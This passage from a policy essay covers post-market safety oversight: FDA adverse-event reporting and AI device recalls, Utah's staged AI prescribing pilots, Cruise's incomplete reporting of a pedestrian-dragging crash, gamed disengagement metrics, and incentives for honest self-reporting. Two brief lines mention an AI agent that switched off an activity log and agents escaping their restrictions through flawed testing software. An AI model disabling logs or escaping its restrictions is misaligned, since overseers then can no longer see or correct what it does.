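Some doctors want the FDA to rely less on review before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, the physicians Dreyer and Hillis argue that officials refuse devices too often because they treat the first decision as their only real chance to stop them. They say that a chest X-ray program from Harrison.ai can identify 124 findings abroad, but that the FDA has authorised it for only five. Dreyer and Hillis both have ties to Harrison.ai, and their figures cover product availability but not patient outcomes. Their proposal also needs a monitoring system that finds problems quickly.

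The present system relies on manufacturers, who must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. The deadline is usually 30 days after the company learns of the event, and five working days in the most urgent cases. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. RAPS says more than 95% of the reports there come from manufacturers.

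Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how promptly companies filed initial adverse event reports between September 2019 and December 2022. Nearly 30% of the reports were late or lacked the dates needed to tell. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025), 9.1% were filed after more than 180 days. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. The FDA could therefore reduce late reporting substantially by focusing on a few companies.

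Missing reports would be harder to fix. The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer learns of the event, so a company can meet it every time and still not report injuries that hospitals never told it about. An editorial published with the study called for active surveillance using data from routine care, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). Officials would then search health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports.

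For about two decades, the FDA also kept some of the reports it did receive out of public view. Its alternative summary reporting programme let manufacturers of certain devices send periodic summaries of known problems instead of individual public reports. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. For surgical staplers made by Covidien, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one listed nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The companies had reported what the rules required, but a surgeon who checked the public database would have thought the staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data.

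#### Errors that look like normal operation

AI devices add another difficulty because their failures can be hard to notice. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when a program misses a small tumour, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient. The doctor may find the tumour a year later and never connect it with the program, or may blame the colleague who read the scan.

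Even when someone files a report, it may not show whether AI contributed to the problem. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 MAUDE reports on AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them, but 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. An investigator would need to know what data the software received, what the doctor did with its output and which version was running, because a retrained device could behave differently on the same scan a month later.

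### Early recalls of AI devices

Recalls are further evidence of how AI devices perform after sale. A recall can mean a repair or a software correction as well as removal from the market. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, which involved only 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

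Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues also estimated that 3.4% of AI devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk of a first recall therefore fell from about 3.4% in the first year to an average of about 1.6% a year over the next two. Many of the faults probably existed at clearance, and a longer trial period might have caught some of them.

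Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Among recalled devices, those without reported testing averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested in new trials. Some testing therefore seems better than none, but these averages don't show an advantage for new trials over existing data. The study relied on public summaries, which may have left out tests of some devices counted as untested.

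Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but say this needs more research. The gap may also arise because large companies sell to more hospitals and have more staff looking for faults. A device with few users and no recalls could be one that nobody has checked. Recall counts are therefore a poor basis for rewarding or punishing companies, since the most careful ones may recall the most devices.

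Lee and colleagues propose either testing devices on new patients before sale or granting clearances that lapse if confirmatory data don't arrive. In a university news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, described the second option as "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work." That option would apply a time limit like Japan's for regenerative medicines to American software. The FDA would have to enforce the limit, and its record on resolving recalls is mixed. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

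### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency in charge of that rule agrees. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines under such an agreement. Legion Health has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines. In October, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that these would cost patients from $4.99 a month.

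All three pilots reduce human review in stages.

| Company | Doctors approve before the prescription goes out | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250, with more than 98% agreement needed | Next 1,000, with more than 99% needed | Monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | A second stage of 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

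Legion's limits allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. Published accounts of Nolla's schedule conflict. The schedule above matches the one in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors approve every prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have refused. In the last stage, the monthly sample covers at least 10% of cases.

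#### What each stage could detect

In the first stage, a doctor can catch a wrong drug or a dangerous combination before the patient takes anything. But the doctor may know little beyond what the AI collected, so if a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, both the doctor and the AI could miss it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and the state later listed better record requirements among its improvements to the pilot.

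High agreement also doesn't prove that the AI is right. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that State of Utah officials prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the AI could share the doctors' mistakes, and a doctor who sees its recommendation first may be inclined to agree. A hundred patients are also far too few to reveal an error that affects one in a thousand.

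The second stage can reveal the side effects and complaints that arise when nobody checks first. A doctor who spots a mistake can still contact the patient. A day's delay probably matters little for an acne cream, but it could matter a great deal for the blood thinners on Doctronic's list.

By the third stage, doctors see only a fraction of the cases. If they review 10% at random, they have a 90% chance of missing any single dangerous prescription. Sampling is better at detecting a general decline, such as an update that doubles the number of disagreements. The state depends on someone reporting rare and serious errors to find them.

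#### Who reports the errors

Doctronic does most of the reporting. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires monthly reports with agreement rates, complaints and a random selection of cases. Doctronic must also report any bad outcome from a prescription renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to a hospital may never tell the company. Pharmacists can question a renewal, but they take their concerns to Doctronic's doctors.

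Doctronic faces some outside checks. It has to tell patients how to complain to the state, and patients keep their right to sue. The state is legally required to audit the pilots and has brought in third parties to check Doctronic's data. In October 2026, it signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A hospital that treats the patient is more likely to notice harm than a company that handles only the refill.

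For pilots such as Nolla's, the state requires companies to report severe events within 24 hours. A report immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores full human review. The pause protects other patients while officials investigate, but it also gives the company a reason to describe an event as less than severe. If the company thinks someone will find out, it also has a reason to report the event accurately, because it could lose the whole agreement and be sued.

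#### Changing the terms during the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes their complaint that people with medical backgrounds should review every proposal before it starts. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had done so. It refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still approving every renewal.

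The state did tighten the terms, however. Under the original agreement, Doctronic's AI could have moved to the second stage after 250 patients in total, so routine blood pressure renewals could have let it renew blood thinners without prior approval. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the state must approve the move. Officials also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. With a single yes-or-no decision, they would have had to settle these terms before the first patient.

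Progress has been slow. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, on 2,317 refill requests between January and September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. It may have been properly cautious with the rest, or patients may have failed the identity checks or given up. If only completed requests count towards the new threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it. Doctronic has publicly emphasised 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Those claims may be true, but they omit the low completion rate.

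Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. If it did, Utah's staged approval would not replace FDA clearance.

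## Automated vehicles: permits in stages and the Cruise case

California was licensing driverless cars in stages years before Utah tried the same approach with prescriptions. A company in California first tests its cars with a person behind the wheel, then without one, before offering them to the public. In October 2023, Cruise, one of the two leading companies, failed to tell several regulators that its car had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Official orders and an investigation commissioned by Cruise and its owner record what Cruise's staff knew, what they told officials and how the officials found out the rest.

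### Permits for the road and permits for passengers

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

| Permit | What the company must supply | What it may then do |
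|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a safety driver | Trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or equivalent | Test with someone ready to take over |
| DMV driverless testing | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews | Test with nobody at the wheel |
| DMV deployment | 50,000 more miles without a driver and a safety case | Offer the cars to the public within set limits |
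| CPUC pilot | A DMV testing permit | Carry passengers free of charge |
| CPUC deployment | A DMV deployment permit and a passenger safety plan | Charge fares |

The mileage figures date from April 2026, when the state revised its rules. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The revised rules also introduced the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

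A deployment permit sets limits on where and when the cars can run. Cruise's first, in 2021, let its cars run in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles an hour.

The CPUC reviews each company separately. Its *Resolution TL-19145* explains that an applicant for driverless service must follow the general rules for hired passenger vehicles and that the agency collects data throughout the programme. These reviews can take months. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a request in January 2026, supplemented it in May and got approval in August (CPUC, 2026). The DMV's revision did not change the CPUC's requirements, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

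The DMV can suspend a deployment permit if the cars are unsafe or the company has misrepresented safety information. It can suspend a testing permit over any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The suspension must be immediate if public safety requires it. The company can demand a hearing, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. The maker of Makena, by contrast, could keep selling the drug while contesting its withdrawal.

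The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather conditions it can operate in, so officials can respond to a problem without shutting down the whole service.

### Cruise on the eve of the crash

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to expand the service incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

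A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed. The company still wanted to expand, and the DMV's director was due at its offices on October 3 to discuss this.

### The dragging and the meetings that followed

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car would normally pull out of traffic.

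Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so the report is better evidence of what Cruise knew than of what officials saw.

Cruise learned about the dragging quickly. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer named Matt Wood told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved after the impact. By 6:28 a.m., Cruise had the full 45-second video from nine cameras. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meeting with government officials.

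Early news reports had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting those reports. The leaders decided not to update the account they had already given the press to say that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff were still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Its first federal meeting was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationwide. Notes from a call to prepare for it recorded the second movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. When Cruise played the video, Wood's internet connection failed. Officials did not see the dragging clearly, if at all, and nobody from Cruise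 mentioned it.

| Officials | Video shown on October 3 | What Cruise told them about the dragging that day | How they learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Full video, interrupted, with a copy sent that afternoon | Nothing | From the copy |
| DMV | Disputed | Nothing explicit | From another government agency |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times | Confirmed it when asked | By watching the video |
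| CPUC | None | Nothing | Cruise sent the full video on October 19 |

The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the end. Other employees had heard that a participant was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed.

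Cruise and the CPUC also disagree about whether the company offered to show the video. A CPUC analyst who took Cruise's call said under oath that the company did not. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), swore to receiving no unprompted offer from Cruise, which sent the video after the agency requested it in writing. But a Cruise manager wrote in an internal document on October 10, before the dispute began, that the company had offered to show it.

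#### Two written reports

Federal rules also required a written report within a day, describing what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to lawyers who did know. The report left the dragging out. The same paralegal filed the ten-day update without legal review, stating that there was nothing new to add.

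Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision. That is hard to accept, because the form's instructions include the words "post-crash details". Cruise first described the dragging in a federal crash report on November 3, after GM had urged it to revise its account.

### Suspension, fines and closure

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe performance and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it also lost its permission to carry passengers in driverless cars, which depended on the DMV permit. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that an update would have kept the car still after the crash.

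The fines came much later.

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding a full account for 15 days |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Leaving the dragging out of two crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Attorney's Office | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation |

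The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 a day, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum allowed. Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's passenger permit stayed suspended even after the company agreed to pay the fine.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days. Cruise also had to say which safety results would justify expanding its service and which would require cutting it back. Some of this information would have been useful to the DMV before it allowed deployment.

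The findings differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that the evidence did not establish intent. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two documents don't flatly contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel looked at all of Cruise's dealings with officials, while the charge concerned a written report.

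The CPUC didn't need to settle the question, because its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) says that a company can break the agency's honesty rule by leaving out essential facts, whatever it intended. That makes a violation easier to prove when the people who wrote a report weren't the ones who knew the facts.

Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut 24% of its staff in December. A year later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. Cruise might have failed even if it had reported everything on the first day, but the suspension clearly hurt it more than the fines did. GM reported losing over $700 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, less than a third of one day's losses at that rate.

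### Did the stages encourage silence?

Staged approval gave Cruise something to lose by reporting bad news. Cruise was asking the DMV for a larger fleet on the same day it had to explain the crash. Two weeks later, a DMV official told the company that the agency wanted to close the matter before returning to the expansion plan. If Cruise had already held unlimited permission, it would not have had to worry about a delay to its next stage.

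The same arrangement let the DMV stop the service 22 days after the crash. The car was operating under the deployment permit when it hit the woman, but the DMV also suspended driverless testing because the test cars might respond in the same way. A company that hides a fault in one stage can therefore lose permission to operate in the others.

It is less clear that honesty would have helped Cruise. The car's behaviour was a ground for suspension, so Cruise could have lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything. Disclosure is easier to justify when it brings a limited response, as in the earlier example of the server company. The DMV had responded in a limited way in August, when it asked for a smaller fleet after the fire engine crash. Its new power to limit fleets by place, speed or weather could make such responses more common, but companies cannot count on them until they see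 officials use that power for promptly reported faults.

California's rules also left a gap. Cruise believed that the DMV's collision form, which includes a written account, applied only to cars on a testing permit. If so, the DMV required less detail about collisions once a company's cars were serving the public. Reporting duties should increase as the public's exposure to the cars does. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting, but it is unclear from the DMV's announcement how this would change a case like Cruise's.

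Financial incentives explain only part of what happened. Cruise sent different people to different meetings, and some of the people who briefed officials had not seen the full video. It also sent that video to NHTSA the same afternoon, which would have made little sense if it had planned to hide the dragging from everyone. A larger fine might have made managers check the reports more carefully, but Cruise also needed someone responsible for giving every agency the same complete account.

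#### How the omission came out

Cruise dealt with several agencies that talked to each other. City officials watched the video without interruption on October 3 and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. A city politician then told a *Forbes* reporter about the dragging, and *Forbes* published the claim on October 6. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the footage and received it on October 13. If Cruise had dealt with only one regulator, and a bad internet connection had interrupted the video, the omission could have lasted much longer.

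The car's cameras also kept recording, whatever its makers later chose to report. Such a record would have been the most useful safeguard against the server company, but the company's agent disabled that safeguard when it switched off the activity log.

### What federal crash reports reveal

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. Under the version that applied to Cruise, the first report was due within a day and an update was due on the tenth day.

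NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report many lesser ones monthly. Minor crashes involving driverless cars generally need reporting only if they cause more than $1,000 in property damage. The extra time could make reports more accurate, since a company should know more about a crash after five days than after one. But the regulator may also learn of a dangerous fault later, while other cars with the same software are still on the road.

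Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report out of public view, including the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. In the entries published in 2025, the narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes in Austin were blacked out, while Waymo's were readable. NHTSA could still read both, but the public couldn't tell from the Tesla entries whether the robotaxi had caused the crash or been sitting still when someone hit it. It was also harder for outsiders to notice that something was missing from a report, the way the *Forbes* reporter had with Cruise.

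The order is also limited as a measure of safety because it counts crashes but not total miles driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. And it misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

Crash reports would have revealed Waymo's problem with school buses only after a car had hit something, quite possibly a child. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing them while stopped 19 times since the start of the school year. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. The district recorded more violations after Waymo updated its software, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

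Testing before release is especially likely to miss rare faults. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A fault that appears on average once in five million miles has about a 1% chance of appearing in the 50,000 driverless miles that California now requires before deployment. Even 500,000 miles of testing would miss it about nine times out of ten. Companies can improve the odds by staging dangerous situations in simulation or on a track, but only if someone thinks to test the relevant situation, such as a pedestrian lying in front of the car.

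### Disengagements: a number that companies could improve on paper

For years, the best-known figures on driverless cars in California were counts of disengagements. Companies testing there had to tell the DMV each year how often the automated system handed over control or the safety driver took over for safety reasons. Journalists divided miles driven by disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

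A company's disengagement rate depended heavily on what it counted. Apple said in its 2018 report that it had changed its method that July. Before then, its cars had disengaged about once a mile. Afterward, Apple counted only "important" disengagements and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Apple may have had a good reason to separate serious failures from cautious takeovers, but better cars could not account for such a sudden drop.

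A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads. Worse, it could discourage its drivers from taking over, which would make the results look safer but the tests more dangerous. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's president, criticised the measure in a 2020 essay, "The Disengagement Myth". Disengagement reports also covered only testing, not cars already carrying paying passengers.

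Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for several years, although its customers used its driver-assistance software there. Tesla did not treat this driving as autonomous testing under the state's rules because a human had to supervise the software.

The 2026 rules focus instead on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and they require companies to report miles travelled. These measures are closer to what the public cares about, but they need careful definitions because a car can reduce hard braking by braking too late. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. A regulator that rewarded low braking counts could encourage the same choice.

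The CPUC has added its own requirements for passenger companies, which must now report data on both pilot and deployed services under its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The agency is still revising its wider programme, and its proposed *Track 1A Decision* leaves rules for unaccompanied children until later.

### Britain's offences for withheld safety information

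Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes honesty about safety part of the approval system. To get a self-driving vehicle authorised, a company must accept responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Ministers must set the safety standard in a statement of safety principles, and it must require vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company running vehicles with no human in charge also needs an operator's licence.

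The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information they have to provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence involving a death or serious injury. Each company must also name an individual who is responsible for its information. That person can be prosecuted too, but has a defence if they took reasonable precautions.

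This last rule addresses a weakness that the Cruise investigation exposed. Quinn Emanuel found "no captain of the ship", and a paralegal had ended up writing the federal reports. A named executive facing prison would have a strong reason to ask what the engineers knew before signing anything. But the executive might also want to avoid learning more than the law requires, so the government still has to specify what companies must test and monitor. The Act separately provides for inspectors who look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, which could make employees more willing to talk.

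The main scheme was not yet due to operate in late 2026. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots from spring 2026. So there is no evidence yet on whether the threat of prison makes companies more candid.

### The UN's safety case and monitoring rules

The draft UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working group approved in January 2026, is meant to connect what a manufacturer claims before approval with what happens afterwards. To get approval, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case explaining why the vehicle is safe enough. Authorities assess the safety case alongside tests on tracks and public roads. Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer must monitor it, report serious events and check whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

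If the safety case says that a car will stop for school buses, repeated failures to stop would be evidence against the approval under these rules, even if nobody had been hurt. But the manufacturer does the monitoring, so it would have to look for those failures or accept reports from others, such as the Austin school district.

The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled its final vote on the regulation for June 2026. Such regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one was not due to apply before early 2027. Countries that apply it will be able to recognise one another's approvals. The United States is not part of the agreement behind the regulation and will keep relying on manufacturers' own certification, but it could adopt a parallel set of global rules that the forum has also prepared.

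## Penalties, protected reporting and independent checks

A manufacturer that monitors its own vehicles, as the draft UN regulation requires, may be the only one to know that something has gone wrong. Drug companies, device makers and AI developers are often in the same position. A regulator can make reporting a problem less damaging for them than hiding it, but only if there is a fair chance that someone else will find it.

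### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a regulator should charge a company that reports its own violation. If the company stays silent, inspectors discover the violation with probability p and impose a penalty s, so silence costs p × s on average. If the company reports, it pays a smaller charge r for certain. A company that cares only about average cost will report if r is no more than p × s.

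If a company that hides a violation has a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, its expected fine is $2 million. Charging just under $2 million for a reported violation therefore makes reporting slightly cheaper than silence. This discount of about 80% barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose almost as much as it would without the discount. The regulator saves money because it no longer has to inspect companies that have confessed.

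The less likely inspectors are to find a violation, the larger the discount has to be. If they miss half the violations they examine, the real chance of a fine falls to 10%, and the charge has to fall below $1 million.

A company might also report a minor violation to draw attention away from a major one. To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell propose that the regulator keep inspecting companies that report minor violations, though less often than companies that report nothing. Suppose the most a company can pay in total is $10 million, and the charge is $2 million for reporting a major violation and $1 million for reporting a minor one. Under their formula, the regulator inspects 20% of the companies that report nothing, 11% of those that report a minor violation and none of those that report a major one. A company with a major violation then expects to pay $2 million whatever it reports, so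 it gains nothing from a partial confession.

Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They also noted that some companies underestimate the risk of a penalty or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unusually hard to catch. An AI developer that tested its model in private may well be hard to catch. If it puts the chance of discovery at 2%, it will pay no more than $200,000 to confess. A $2 million charge will therefore draw confessions only from companies that inspectors were fairly likely to catch anyway.

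### When a report also costs the permit

Suppose the company's product will earn $100 million, and the regulator withdraws permission whenever it learns of a violation, whoever reports it. Reporting costs the company $100 million plus the charge. Staying silent has an expected cost of 20% of $110 million, or $22 million, assuming that discovery comes early enough to wipe out all the earnings. Even if the regulator drops the charge when the company reports, the company can expect to lose $78 million less by staying silent.

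As with the server company earlier, the regulator can encourage honest reporting by limiting how much it costs. A suspension costing $20 million, plus a charge just under $2 million, would make reporting slightly cheaper than silence. If the regulator insisted on withdrawing permission instead, the fine for silence would have to exceed $400 million.

A higher chance of discovery also helps. If that chance is 60%, staying silent costs the company $66 million, so the regulator could impose a suspension three times as costly on a company that reports honestly and still get the report. Better checks therefore let a regulator protect the public more firmly after someone reports a problem.

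Kaplow and Shavell's charges punish a company for something it has already done, whereas a permit affects what its product will do next. Waiving a fine endangers no one, but ignoring a dangerous fault could kill people. It therefore makes sense to waive the fine for prompt reports and to base any restrictions on how dangerous the fault is. If the company found the fault through its own testing and broke no rule, the reporting charge should be zero, because charging for bad results would discourage testing.

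### How aviation protects people who report

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a confidential programme since 1975 that lets anyone report a hazard, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Because the FAA punishes violations, the reports go to the space agency NASA, under rules set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

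Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA stamps the strip that carries the pilot's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved, warns the FAA about urgent hazards and publishes its findings.

The FAA may still learn about the climb from a controller. It can then open a case and find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that the report was filed on time. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies, along with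 the reporter's identity.

A company's report about its own product differs from a pilot's report in several ways. Thousands of pilots use the same airports, so officials can fix a confusing instruction without knowing who misheard it. An approval decision must concern a specific product, and there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could probably guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Pilots also gain little from leaving a hazard in place, while a company may earn a great deal by continuing to sell a faulty product. Waiving fines removes one of a pilot's main reasons to stay silent, but a company would still fear losing sales.

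An AI version would probably work better for hazards that several developers share, such as a flaw in common testing software that lets agents escape their restrictions. Engineers could report near misses without asking a regulator to decide anything about their employer. Companies could also send in copies of their internal reports, as aviation organisations do with NASA.

#### The objection to immunity

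One objection is that immunity excuses wrongdoing. Two pilots can make the same careless mistake, and only the one who didn't file a report will be suspended from flying. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people who report still face roughly the penalty they would have expected had they not reported, but that doesn't work here because the FAA waives the whole penalty.

The waiver is narrow. It excludes deliberate violations, and the FAA can still record a violation, which prevents the pilot from getting another waiver for five years. The waiver still weakens deterrence, but probably only slightly for honest mistakes, which pilots already have strong reasons to avoid. This reasoning is much weaker for a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product.

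Immunity may also matter less than confidentiality. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was the programme's vital provision. A pilot who thinks nobody else noticed the mistake needs only an assurance that NASA won't pass on their name, but immunity matters more to one who suspects a controller has already reported it.

### Whether firms that report also behave better

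Lenient treatment of firms that report their own violations is easier to justify if those firms are safer. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) uses this policy to study what leads firms to report.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a firm was policing itself, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the study, however, they found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases at facilities with clean records but not at those with a history of problems.

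This doesn't prove that reporting made anyone safer, because managers who already planned to improve may have been more willing to disclose. A regulator could still use a report from a firm with a good record as a reason to inspect it less. It should be more careful with a firm that has a bad record, because that firm could be confessing to something small in the hope of fewer inspections. Most AI developers have too short a regulatory record for officials to tell which kind of firm they are.

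### What Boeing withheld

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. This group decided how much training US airline pilots needed. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that the group, not knowing that MCAS could operate over a wider range of speeds, deleted all mention of it from its final report in July 2017. US airlines' manuals and training materials then left it out too.

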